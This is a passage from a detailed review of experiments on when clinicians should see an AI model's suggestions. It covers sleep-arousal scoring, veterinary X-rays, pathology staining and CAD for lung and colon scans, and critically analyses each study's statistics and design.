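Timing made no significant difference overall. Relative F1 was about 3% higher with help from the start, with a confidence interval from 4% lower to 8% higher. Help from the start raised relative F1 by 13% when the assistance was black-box and lowered it by 6% when it was transparent, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model performed about equally well on the two recordings in each of these pairs, so dividing by its F1 has little effect here. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer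 either timing for placing individual arousals correctly.

The main F1 result is that relative F1 was about 30% higher with transparent assistance, which includes explanations, than with black-box assistance in the QC pass. When scorers had assistance from the start, the difference was 8% and not significant. Relative F1 is the scorers' F1 divided by the model's F1, and about half of the 30% arises because the model's F1 was lower on the recording with explanations (0.66) than on the one without (0.75). The scorers' own F1 was 13% higher with explanations (0.59) than without (0.52).

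That adjustment may not be fair. It would be if a recording that is hard for the model were equally hard for the scorers, but the scorers had already labelled these recordings alone and kept nearly all of their own marks, so a weaker model would not necessarily have lowered their performance in proportion. A better measure for the QC recordings is how much each scorer improved on their own first pass. For F1, the study reports this improvement only for both recordings combined, so it can't settle how much the explanations helped.

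The content of the explanations is another reason for care. The model's suggestions depended most on abdominal breathing movements, pulse and chest movements, whereas the scoring rules require a change in brain waves. One scorer remarked that the model's data differed greatly from what an evaluator normally looks at, and others noticed arousals marked while the patient was awake. In the *ALPEC* tests, a version of the model without any brain-wave, eye or chin-muscle signals reached an F2 of 0.62, almost as good as a version that used only one brain-wave signal (0.65). Breathing clearly carries information about arousals, but a scorer who sees a plot of breathing changes might also accept an event that the rules would exclude. Scorers generally added more marks when they had explanations, and most added marks were correct by the clinic's labels. The published results against the consensus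 combine both kinds of assistance, so they don't show whether explanations helped scorers choose better or only made them accept more suggestions.

### Counting arousals

A scorer who misses ten arousals and marks ten that didn't happen still gets the total right, and doctors usually read the total. So Kraft and colleagues also compared totals, again using the clinic's labels. The timing of the model's help made a large difference to the totals.

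The first measure was the percentage error, which is the scorer's count minus the reference count, divided by the reference count. Most scorers undercounted. Averaged over both kinds of assistance, the error was 24 percentage points less negative when scorers used the model in the QC pass than when they used it from the start (confidence interval 14 to 34 points). The median error was −14% in the QC pass with explanations and −43% with black-box suggestions from the start.

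The second measure compared the scorers with the model:

Improvement ratio = model's count error ÷ count error of the scorer with the model

A ratio above 1 means that the scorer came closer to the reference than the model did. The ratio was about four times as high when scorers used the model in the QC pass as when they used it from the start. Both timing effects were statistically significant, but the gain over working alone within the QC recordings was not. There, the average miscount fell from 35 arousals to 21 with explanations and from 31 to 27 without them, which could be due to chance with eight scorers.

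These results depend on the clinic's labels even more than the F1 results do. On the two QC recordings together, scorers averaged 107 marks working alone and 154 after the QC pass. If the clinic's count of 160 is right, the QC pass removed almost all of the error. If the consensus count of 76 is right, scorers were already marking too many, and the QC pass made the error about two and a half times as large. The consensus count is low partly because it excludes any arousal that too few scorers marked, so 76 is probably not right either. Still, the claim that the QC pass corrected an undercount depends on accepting the clinic's higher count.

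The recordings are a second problem. Every scorer used the same recording for the same condition, so a difference between conditions could be a difference between patients. The model's counts for the full nights show how unlike the recordings were:

| Condition | Arousals in the clinic's labels | Model's marks | Model's overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| QC pass, transparent | 209 | 331 | 58% |
| QC pass, black-box | 290 | 391 | 35% |
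| From the start, black-box | 233 | 263 | 13% |
| From the start, transparent | 230 | 254 | 10% |

The model's count was off by 122 and 101 arousals on the QC recordings, but only by 30 and 24 on the start recordings. This error is the numerator of the improvement ratio. If a scorer's final count were off by 25 on all four recordings, the ratios would be about 4.9 and 4.0 for the QC recordings and 1.2 and 1.0 for the start recordings. The QC pass would appear to have a roughly fourfold advantage even though the scorer did equally well on every recording.

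The experiment used only the hours before 1 a.m., so these full-night figures don't apply to it directly. In the scored parts of the QC recordings, the model made 210 marks and the clinic made 160. That is an overcount of 31%, compared with 45% for the two full nights. Exact figures for the scored parts of the start recordings have not been published. The imbalance may have been smaller than the table shows, but it could still explain a good part of the fourfold difference.

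The percentage error does not include the model's error, so it avoids this problem. But it may still favour the QC recordings, because the model offered more suggestions per arousal on them. Based on the full-night figures, a scorer who accepted 60% of the model's suggestions and marked nothing else would undercount arousals by about 12% on the QC recordings and about 33% on the start recordings. That 21-point gap would appear even if timing had no effect. Real scorers also made marks of their own, so the example shows only that the choice of recordings could produce a gap of the size observed.

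The significance tests can't show whether the differences came from the conditions or from the recordings. They treat the eight scorers as a sample from a larger group but the four recordings as fixed, so they show only that the scorers behaved consistently on these four nights. With one recording per condition, the experiment can't show whether the pattern would appear on other nights. Rotating the recordings, so that each one appeared in every condition for some of the scorers, would have separated the two explanations without adding scoring time.

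### Time and preference

The median QC session took 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without, compared with 36 and 18 minutes for sessions with help from the start. The study's procedure defines a QC session as manual scoring followed by a review, so the QC times almost certainly include both, although the paper doesn't state this outright. If so, the QC pass takes an extra 30 minutes with explanations or 20 without, for about three hours of a patient's sleep. If the times covered only the review, the difference would be larger.

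The paper does not give the time for the manual pass alone, so a clinic can't use it to judge whether help from the start is faster than using no model. That may be the more important question for a busy laboratory. The recordings also differed in the number of arousals to mark, but that is unlikely to explain a twofold difference in time.

Explanations roughly doubled the time in both arrangements. This was partly due to the experiment itself, because the instructions required scorers to engage with the explanations, and scorers sped up once they knew them. Kraft and colleagues expect the extra time to shrink with practice but think the second pass will remain time-consuming. One scorer said the explanations made the work much faster. With help from the start, this scorer's session with explanations did take only about two-thirds as long as the black-box one, but in the QC pass explanations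 roughly doubled the scorer's time.

In the shortest session, a black-box one that took 5 minutes, HU-5 had the suggestions from the start, checked only those, and accepted nearly all of them. By the clinic's labels, HU-5's total was also the most accurate of the eight in that condition. The model overcounted only slightly on that recording, so accepting its suggestions gave a total close to the clinic's. HU-5 estimated that the model had marked 95% of arousals correctly. On the two QC recordings, 62% of the model's suggestions were correct by the clinic's labels and 35% by the consensus. HU-5 would have been just as confident on a recording where this strategy failed.

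Six of the eight scorers preferred to use the model from the start, and one preferred the QC pass. Those who gave reasons mentioned ease, speed and greater confidence. None of them had seen how accurate their labels were either way, so their preference is weak evidence of which approach produces better work. But it does matter to a clinic that wants its staff to use a QC pass every day.

The scorers liked the explanations even more. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the model's usefulness 9.0 on average with explanations and 7.4 without, and their trust in it 8.8 and 7.3. Their trust in the model with explanations was slightly higher than their confidence in their own manual work, which they rated 8.4. Seven of the eight would use the system as it was or with small changes. The ratings are probably somewhat generous, because the scorers were volunteers who had spent an average of five and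 a half hours with a moderator from the project. The ratings also cover each kind of assistance as a whole and do not separate the QC pass from help at the start.

One scorer found it easier to have the suggestions from the start but warned that this was "somewhat tempting for newcomers". The experiment could not test that because it included no newcomers.

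## What changes when radiologists must answer before seeing the model?

Fogliato and colleagues gave everyone the same 40 dog X-rays, whereas Kraft and colleagues used a different patient's recording for each condition. Eleven veterinary radiologists saw the model's answers from the start (the start group). Eight others had to record provisional labels for each image before the answers appeared (the provisional group). Nobody worked in both orders, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the radiologists.

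### Two groups, the same X-rays

The radiologists all worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the model. The researchers chose 24 and balanced the groups by experience and previous work labelling data for AI, but only 19 completed the task. Median experience was nine years in both groups.

For each image, the radiologists said whether each of 33 findings was present, how likely it was, and whether they would want a colleague's second opinion. The model gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle, or flag, appeared beside any finding that scored at least 60%. Every answer was set to "no" by default, so radiologists had to change it only to report a finding.

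| | Start group | Provisional group |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agree with the model | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings marked as present | 7% | 8% |
| Jump at the 60% threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Precision | 42% | 39% |
| Recall | 84% | 83% |
| Kappa among the radiologists | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
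| Images on which the model's help was useful | 36% | 17% |

The default answers and the rarity of the findings make the overall percentages hard to interpret. The model flagged only 11% of the possible findings, so someone who left every answer at "no" would have agreed with it 89% of the time, as often as the provisional group did. That person would also have been 93% accurate, better than either group, because only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings (40 images × 33) were present according to the reference labels.

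The flagged findings are more informative. The start group accepted 71% of them and the provisional group 65%, which suggests that the early flags had some influence. But the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers counted a p-value below 0.1 as significant, where most studies use 0.05, and tested only whether the start group agreed more with the model. The p-values were 0.04 for overall agreement and 0.07 for flagged findings. A test for a difference in either direction would roughly double both, putting them above 0.05.

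### What a jump at the threshold reveals

A radiologist may agree with the model because both recognised the same thing in the image. To isolate the influence of the model's flag, a red triangle, Fogliato and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity. Findings with confidence scores of 59% and 61% are about equally likely to be present, but only the one at 61% has a triangle. If the triangle had no influence, the share of radiologists who marked a finding would rise smoothly with the model's confidence. A jump at 60% suggests that the triangle changed some answers.

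In its simplest form, the calculation fits this equation to each group's answers:

Chance of marking a finding = a + b × model's confidence + c × flag

The flag is 1 if the confidence score is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise. In the model, b measures the gradual rise and c measures the size of the jump. The jump was 0.24 in the start group and 0.11 in the provisional group, a significant difference (p < 0.01).

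The raw answers near the threshold show the same pattern. The start group marked 20% of the findings that scored between 55% and 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. In the provisional group, the share rose only from 25% to 40%.

The provisional group's jump of 0.11 is odd, because its eight members gave their first answers without seeing any flags. They later saw roughly 1,160 flags and added 47 of the flagged findings, which would raise the rate by about 0.04. Unless these additions clustered just above the threshold, most of the jump has another cause. The findings just above 60% may be easier to see than those just below, or a straight line may fit the data badly. Either problem would affect both groups, because they read the same images. The difference between the two jumps, 0.13, is therefore a better estimate of the extra influence of early flags than the other group's full jump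 of 0.24.

The model influenced radiologists more on some findings than on others. When it flagged a finding that needed no urgent care, the start group accepted it 76% of the time and the provisional group 65%. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%. The gap was also concentrated in findings on which the lead radiologist expected colleagues to disagree (73% and 64%), and it almost vanished for the rest. The researchers chose this breakdown after seeing the main results, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, sleep scoring may be especially open to the model's influence, because a single arousal is rarely urgent and experts often disagree about it.

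### Why the extra agreement brought little accuracy

The start group followed the model more closely and was one percentage point more accurate, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that lead from chance. One might expect a larger lead, because the model alone had an accuracy of 94%, better than both groups.

Fogliato and colleagues attribute the small gain to the start group also following the model when it was wrong. They checked this on the findings where they expected the least disagreement. When the model was right, accuracy was 96% in the start group and 94% in the provisional group. When it was wrong, accuracy was 62% and 66%. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the four-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points. The start group also missed more real findings when the model was right, 11% against 8%. The flags had hardly any effect on acceptance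 for these findings, so they are poorly suited to detecting harm from following flags.

A simpler explanation is that many of the flags were wrong. The model flagged about 145 of the 1,320 findings, and only about 75 of those flags were right. Accepting 6% more of them means about nine extra marks per radiologist. If those marks were as accurate as the flags overall, about five would be right and four wrong, so accuracy would barely change. Even if all nine were right, accuracy would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

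The model was much more reliable when it did not flag a finding. It left about 1,175 findings unflagged, and only about 16 of them were present. The start group marked about 12 fewer of these findings per radiologist (roughly one percentage point), and nearly all of those 12 marks would have been false. This could account for most of the group's small lead in accuracy, although the difference in marks could itself be due to chance (p = 0.18).

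F1 is more useful than accuracy here because it ignores the many findings that everyone correctly left at "no". Calculated from the average precision and recall, F1 is 0.56 for the start group, 0.53 for the provisional group and 0.64 for the model alone. Agreement was also higher within the start group, with a kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.49 in the provisional group, but seeing the same flags can make people's answers more alike whether or not the flags are right.

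### Seventy revisions

Radiologists in the provisional group could revise their answers after seeing the model's, but they changed only 70 of 10,560. They revised about 5% of the answers that differed from the model's. In 47 cases they added a finding that the model had flagged, and in 18 they removed a finding that it had not flagged.

The group made so few changes that its final accuracy can differ from its unaided accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing help from the start with no help. It provides little evidence about what happens when experts seriously reconsider their labels with a model's help, because these experts seldom did. They often spent very little time on the second step.

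At least six in ten of the flags that the provisional group initially passed over were false by the reference labels, so this was not simply stubbornness. An average member left about 57 flagged findings unmarked at first, and at most about 21 of those can have been real, given the group's final recall and number of revisions. Accepting all the passed-over flags would have lowered accuracy.

The radiologists had more to gain from deleting marks. On average, each finished with about 94 marks on findings that the model had not flagged. Since the model missed only about 16 real findings, at least 78 of those marks were false by the reference labels, yet the eight radiologists together removed only 18. Like the sleep scorers, they had no highlights on doubtful marks, although they could see the model's low confidence score beside each one. Some of the marks may also have been right, because the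 reference was only a majority vote.

### Time, second opinions and usefulness

The researchers expected provisional labels to slow people down, but average times were almost identical. Median times were 152 seconds per image in the start group and 139 in the provisional group. The second step may still add time, because the quickest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six, which puts the margin of error on the difference in averages at more than a minute either way. The second step was also short, which may also explain the similar times, since a reviewer who carefully considered differences from the model's labels would need longer.

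Radiologists in the start group seem to have doubted their findings more when the model had not flagged them. They asked for a second opinion on 11% of these findings, against 6% in the provisional group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When a radiologist and the model both reported a finding, the start group asked less often, 1% of the time against 3%. Requests were rare overall, at about 1% of findings, and some radiologists never made one, so a few individuals could have produced these differences. A second opinion on a doubtful critical finding is probably worth having, and accuracy scores don't measure this benefit of early help.

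Radiologists who had the model's help from the start rated it more highly. They called it useful on 36% of images, compared with 17% in the provisional group, though this difference (p = 0.11) did not meet even the researchers' lenient standard. The gap was below 10 percentage points for the first five images and reached as much as 30 points for the last five, so the provisional group did not come to like the procedure more with practice. On a scale from 1 to 7, the start group rated the gain in speed at 4.2 and the provisional group at 2.5 (p = 0.05), although there was no difference in measured time. Some of the difference in ratings may be unavoidable, because a person who has already read the image has less use for an answer, and a wrong flag then becomes, in one participant's words, "an extra step to 'ignore' it".

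*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* interviewed people who check skin for melanoma and found that they were often inclined to make their own decision first and then use AI to validate it. One said that AI mostly "confirms, more than changes" the decision. That description fits what the provisional group did, and it suggests that some clinicians may value the second step for reassurance rather than correction.

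Radiologists may also have a legal reason to answer first. In a mock-jury study described by Penn State, a radiologist found no bleeding on a brain scan that AI had flagged as abnormal. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when they had read it both before and after. Reading the scan twice also takes more effort, so jurors may have been rewarding the effort as much as the order.

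The X-ray experiment was artificial because the radiologists had one image per dog and no clinical history, and no animal's treatment depended on their answers. Their rate of accepting flags is still plausible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs and found that, in the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI detected. The X-ray groups rejected 29% and 35% of flags. The hospital's radiologists also accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

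### Pathologists who revised more often

Other experts have been more willing to change their answers. In *iSight*, Leiby, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists to read 200 images of tissue treated by immunohistochemistry, a method that uses antibodies to stain a particular protein. The pathologists recorded the stain's location in the cell, its strength and how much of the tissue it covered, with four options for each. After labelling an image, they saw the model's answers and could revise their own.

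Half of the images came from the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection with existing labels that could serve as a reference:

| | Pathologists before | Pathologists after | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the stain | 68% | 70% | 79% |
| Intensity | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| Quantity | 52% | 56% | 68% |

Accuracy rose on all three questions, but the pathologists gained only about a fifth to a quarter of what they would have gained by copying the model. On these images they changed 256 labels that differed from the model's, for a net gain of roughly 70 correct labels. Leiby and colleagues write at one point that collaboration was better than either partner alone, which is inconsistent with their figures. The reference labels also favour the model, which learned from other labels in the same collection. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the pathologists adopting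 the Atlas's conventions.

Agreement among the pathologists rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on these images. On the other 100, from a Stanford collection without reference labels, it rose from 0.74 to 0.76. The paper calls these figures Cohen's kappa, but its methods section describes the share of matching labels, with no correction for chance, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.49 and 0.55 from the X-ray experiment. With four equally common answers, 25% of labels would match by chance, and 0.63 and 0.70 would correspond to kappas of about 0.51 and 0.60.

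The study had no group that saw the model first, so it can't show whether asking for provisional labels helped or hurt. It also had no group that looked again without the model, so some of the gain may come from the second look itself. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) notes the same problem in a chest X-ray dataset in which 35 radiologists got AI help only on their second review of each case.

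Across both collections, the pathologists adopted the model's answer in 333 of 1,400 disagreements (24%), while the X-ray radiologists revised their answers in about 5%. One possible reason is that the radiologists had more to review, with nearly four disagreements per image spread across 33 findings, while the pathologists had fewer than one per image and only three possible answers. Both groups made almost the same number of changes per image, about 0.22 and 0.24. That may be a coincidence, but it could also happen if people are willing to reconsider only so much on each image before moving on.

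Less experienced readers may also defer to the model more easily. Four of the eight pathologists were residents and a fifth was a fellow, but the reported adoption rates combine all eight, so they don't show whether experience made a difference. The pathologists followed the model most often on location, where the options are not steps on a scale. That makes it less likely that they deferred because moving from "weak" to "moderate" staining feels like a smaller concession than admitting to a missed finding.

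The model's advantage over the expert is probably a better explanation than any of these. Judged by the Atlas's labels, the staining model was 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the pathologists, whereas most of the flags the radiologists passed over were false. Revision rates can be low because experts anchor on their own answers or because the advice isn't worth taking. In the sleep experiment, experts added many marks during the quality-control (QC) passes, so finishing a first pass does not by itself make experts unwilling to revise.

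### Newer experiments with both orders

In one recent comparison, doctors who answered first ended up closer to the model than those who saw its output from the start. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease to test a language model that searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then again after reading the model's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

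Specialists who answered before seeing the model got 48% to 56% of diagnoses right, similar to the 45% to 60% for those who had its help from the start. But when doctors answered first, there were fewer cases where either the doctor or the model was right and the other was wrong (6% to 15%, compared with 12% to 37% with help from the start). The doctors who answered first also corrected 35% to 47% of their initial errors. Junior specialists had good reason to take the model's answers seriously, since it was right in 57% of cases and they were right in 35% when working alone.

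The paper does not describe random assignment, and the start group included less experienced doctors, so differences between the participants could explain part of the contrast. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a provisional answer always protects independent judgement. A doctor who has struggled with a rare case alone may be more willing to adopt a well-argued answer than a radiologist who has just completed a checklist of 33 findings.

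*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the clearest advantage for answering first. Physicians received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, received it alongside the clinical information, or received none. They were most accurate when the advice came after their initial diagnosis and least accurate without it. Physicians who answered first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, which let the researchers study their reasoning but may have made them consider the advice more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

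The best order may also depend on the case. *The Devil's Advocate* reports a randomised crossover experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, each working in both orders. Answering first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could reduce performance in difficult ones. The researchers attribute the losses to experts resisting a challenge to their professional identity. Early AI help caused less resistance but carried a risk of automation bias in simple cases. If these effects are real, an average over all cases could show no difference between the orders even though the order mattered in most of them. A 2026 randomised trial in which clinicians consulted AI as a first or second opinion also found similar averages for the two orders.

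A British trial now enrolling participants should provide a cleaner comparison. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Timing in Chest X-ray Interpretation Using Eye-Tracking* describes a plan for about 20 healthcare professionals to read the same 25 chest X-rays twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's output shown first and once with it shown later. Equipment will record where they look. Using the same people and images in both conditions removes the main weaknesses of the dog X-ray and sleep experiments. But the AI-first condition is unusually strict. Participants will see the AI's output before the X-ray and give an answer based on it, whereas the veterinary radiologists in the start group had the image in front of them from the start. The trial also reveals the AI's output case by case, so it won't test a QC pass over a finished batch.

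## What did computer-aided detection show about simultaneous and second-pass reading?

Radiologists debated when to look at a model's output long before the sleep and dog X-ray experiments. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a scan that may be abnormal. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023) defines the two usual ways of using it. The radiologist can use CAD as a second reader, turning on the marks only after reading the whole scan, or as a concurrent reader, with the marks available from the start.

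With second-reader CAD, readers see the software's marks after each patient, much as the veterinary radiologists saw the model's answers after each image. But searching a chest scan for small growths is more like searching a night's recording for arousals than filling in a checklist of findings.

### Why the software came second

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker, a system for screening mammograms, in June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the system draws the radiologist's attention to suspicious areas after the initial reading, to reduce oversights. In January 2002 the FDA approved a competitor, MammoReader, on the same terms.

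If the purpose is to catch oversights, it makes sense to let the radiologist finish looking first. This order also limits the damage from weak software, because the radiologist has already done a full search for any lesions the software fails to mark.

Software used as a second reader is also easier to test. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, suggests that radiologists read each scan alone and then with the software's marks, in one session. For concurrent software, it suggests two sessions at least four weeks apart so that readers forget the scans. Like the sleep experiment, the single-session test doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of a second look. The guidance allows a comparison with two clinicians reading the same scan, but its usual comparison is with one clinician without software.

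The early preference for second reading lasted. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, note that CAD was most often licensed for second reading. The lung cancer software in *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) was certified as a second opinion, for use after the physician had read the X-ray. By 2023, according to Gleeson and colleagues, most commercial products had been validated for either simultaneous or second reading.

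### Lung scans read both ways

*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38 studies of software for chest images. Only one, a 2007 experiment by Beyer and colleagues, appears in both the concurrent and second-reader groups. Four radiologists searched 50 CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. They first read the scans with the software's marks showing. About 14 weeks later, they read them again without the marks and then turned the marks on.

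| | Without marks | Concurrent | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules found, all sizes | 56.5% | 52.9% | 61.6% |
| Nodules found, above 4 mm | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Time per scan | 294 seconds | 274 seconds | 337 seconds |

The software helped radiologists find more nodules when they used it as a second reader, but it added 43 seconds per scan. Concurrent use saved 20 seconds per scan but did not help them find more. The apparent loss in the first row seems to come mainly from nodules smaller than 1.75 mm, because concurrent reading was not significantly worse than unaided reading for nodules of that size or larger.

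Every radiologist used the concurrent mode first, so practice may have raised both the unaided and the second-reader results in the later session. The gain from 56.5% to 61.6% is more reliable because both figures come from the same session, though looking at the images a second time may account for part of it.

In their review, Li and colleagues swap this experiment's results for the two modes. They list 61.6% and 337 seconds under concurrent reading, and 52.9% and 274 seconds under second reading. This can't be right, because second reading starts with a complete unaided reading, which took 294 seconds, so the whole procedure can't have taken only 274.

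Two conference reports from 2010 reached opposite conclusions about the same task. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read* (2010) describes an experiment at Kobe University in which four radiologists looked for 187 nodules in 48 patients. The order of the sessions varied from scan to scan so that practice would not favor one method. The researchers scored accuracy as the chance that a radiologist rated a real nodule above a false one. On low-dose scans, the average was 0.72 with concurrent marks, 0.71 with second reading and 0.69 without marks, and concurrent reading was significantly faster. Two radiologists did better with concurrent marks and the other two with second reading.

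"Equivalent" may be too strong for that result. On the low-dose scans, neither simultaneous nor second-pass reading was significantly better than reading without the software's marks, so there was little benefit that the order could have changed. The software found only about 60% of nodules.

AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader* reports the other experiment, from the University of Verona, which used 100 patients. Second reading was more sensitive than concurrent reading but took 330 seconds per scan, compared with 195. Two board-certified radiologists did the second reading and two residents did the concurrent reading, so the differences could be due to the readers' experience, the reading order, or both. The residents using the software's marks did not find significantly more nodules than the specialists without them. Nobody tested the residents without the marks, so the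 software may still have helped them a great deal.

### Colon scans read three times

The best-designed of these comparisons comes from CT colonography, in which radiologists search a scan of the colon for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Sixteen experienced radiologists read each scan three times, at least a month apart: once unaided, once with concurrent marks and once with second-reader marks. The researchers randomised the order of the reading modes and the scans. Boone and colleagues analysed 102 of the patients, 56 of whom had at least one polyp.

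| | Unaided | Concurrent | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with polyps identified (sensitivity) | 57.5% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Patients without polyps cleared (specificity) | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Polyps of 6 mm or more found | 51.0% | 54.0% | 60.1% |

To weigh the extra detections against the extra false alarms, the researchers calculated a net benefit:

Net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1 ÷ W) × (1 − p) ÷ p

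W is the number of false alarms that people would accept for one more correct detection. In an earlier survey, patients and health professionals put it at six on average. The other term, p, is the share of the screening population with polyps, which the researchers assumed was 25%. With these values, a point of specificity counts half as much as a point of sensitivity. Second reading gained 6.9 points of sensitivity and lost 2.0 of specificity, for a net benefit of about 6. Concurrent reading gained 4.6 and lost 2.7, for a net benefit of about 3.

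Boone and colleagues conclude that second reading is probably more accurate than concurrent reading. Compared with unaided reading, second reading had a statistically significant net benefit (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 10.5) and concurrent reading did not (−1.9 to 8.3). But the intervals don't compare the two modes directly, and they overlap heavily, so they are weak evidence that one mode beats the other. Boone and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mang and colleagues in which seven moderately experienced readers benefited from both modes, but more from concurrent reading.

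With concurrent marks, the experienced radiologists' average reading time rose from 7.9 to 8.7 minutes per patient. In a separate study of the same software, the average for ten radiologists new to colonography fell from 11.2 to 8.9 minutes. These novices identified more of the patients with polyps (53.2%, up from 39.1%) but cleared fewer of the healthy ones (88.0%, down from 94.1%). Boone and colleagues suspect that the novices paid less attention to unmarked parts of the colon. Practice could also explain some of the faster reading, because the novices had read the same scans unaided two months earlier. They never tried second reading, so the paper's suggestion that it would have helped them even more is an extrapolation from the experienced group.

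None of these comparisons come from mammography, where the second-reader rule began. For lung nodules, Gleeson and colleagues describe the evidence on the two modes as limited and its results as varied, but add that several studies found concurrent reading faster and only slightly less accurate. Most of these experiments had about four readers, which makes a difference of a few percentage points in either direction hard to detect.

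### Why comparing separate studies doesn't settle it

Most studies tested only one mode, so comparing the average for each mode mostly means comparing different studies. Once Beyer's two results are placed in the correct groups, the review contains 12 concurrent studies and 7 second-reader studies that report sensitivity. The change in sensitivity with the software ranged from −4 to +17 percentage points in the concurrent studies, with an average of +6, and from −5 to +17 in the second-reader studies, with an average of +7.

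These similar figures come from different software, readers and diseases, so they don't establish that the two modes work equally well. Fourteen of the review's 19 concurrent studies date from 2019 or later, compared with only 5 of its 20 second-reader studies. If newer software is better, it could hide a real disadvantage of concurrent reading. The tasks also differed, with some readers looking for nodules and others deciding whether a patient had Covid-19 or tuberculosis. The colon experiment used the same radiologists, patients and software in both modes, so far fewer things besides the order could explain a difference.

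The results for time are clearer. The software saved time in all nine concurrent studies that report times and added time in both second-reader studies. Practice may exaggerate the savings, because the review says concurrent experiments start with the unaided session. Practice can't explain the 20 seconds saved in Beyer's study, though, because those radiologists used the marks first. Second reading takes longer because it adds a step to a complete unaided reading.

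### What better detectors change

The software in the Kobe experiment found about 60% of nodules, with roughly one false mark per scan. The software in the Verona experiment found 63%, with four false marks per scan. A later deep-learning system, described in *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* (2022), found 89.6%, with 0.63 false marks per scan. The systems were tested on different scans, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the improvement is large.

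A better detector weakens one of the main arguments for second reading. Suppose concurrent marks cause a radiologist to overlook an extra tenth of the nodules the software has not marked. The radiologist then misses 4 more nodules if the software marks 60 out of 100, but only 1 more if it marks 90. The comparisons from 2007 and 2010 may therefore overstate the risk of showing a current model's suggestions from the start.

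False marks remained a problem for some newer systems. In *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system* (2022), software that matched the sensitivity of unaided radiologists made 0.62 false marks per scan, while the radiologists made 0.11.

An experiment with human helpers also suggests that the quality of the marks matters. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists in a British lung screening trial read scans that radiographers had already marked. They found 90.8% of nodules, compared with 77.5% on their own, and took 7.2 minutes instead of 9.1. False marks rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. So marks visible from the start can improve both speed and sensitivity, even though Beyer's software improved only speed. The radiographers' marks might have helped as much in a second reading, but the experiment did not test this.

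Researchers have also tried a third order for colon scans, in which the radiologist checks the software's marks first and then quickly reviews the unmarked areas. The trial protocol *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography* adopts this method because the software can miss larger masses. Boone and colleagues cite a comparison in which this method was as effective as second reading and took less time. Making the search of unmarked areas a separate step addresses the main danger of concurrent marks, which is that readers may neglect those areas.

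Recent experiments have done little to settle the older question. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, from January 2026, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with marks showing and later without them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes the reverse order, in which 12 doctors diagnosed 40 brain scans alone and then revised their answers after seeing suggestions from the language model GPT-4.1. Each experiment tested one order, while the British chest X-ray trial now enrolling participants is designed to compare both.

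### The advice from Duke

Some recent advice to read first sounds as if it came from such a comparison. *AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can't Replace Your Doctor*, a *Time* essay by Doraiswamy and Benioff (2025), describes a Duke University test of software for detecting swelling and small bleeds in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. According to the essay, the software helped expert radiologists find subtle spots but also raised false alarms. The Duke team, which included Doraiswamy, concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully first and then use the software as a second opinion, "not the other way around".

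The essay draws on *AI-Assisted Detection of Amyloid-related Imaging Abnormalities (ARIA)* (Petrella, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's abstract describes a literature review and early experience of checking the software's quality in use. It reports higher sensitivity and lower specificity, and proposes a workflow that combines expert interpretation with a review of the AI's marks. It reports no comparison of the two orders, so the advice appears to be an inference from the false alarms.

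In a larger study of similar software, *Assessing the impact of automated assistive automated detection and severity grading software*, Liseune, Magalhães and colleagues (2025) had 16 radiologists read 199 cases with and without the software. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the software raised sensitivity for swelling from 71% to 87% and lowered specificity from 92% to 83%, without adding reading time. These results support Duke's description of the trade-off but again provide no evidence for its recommended order.

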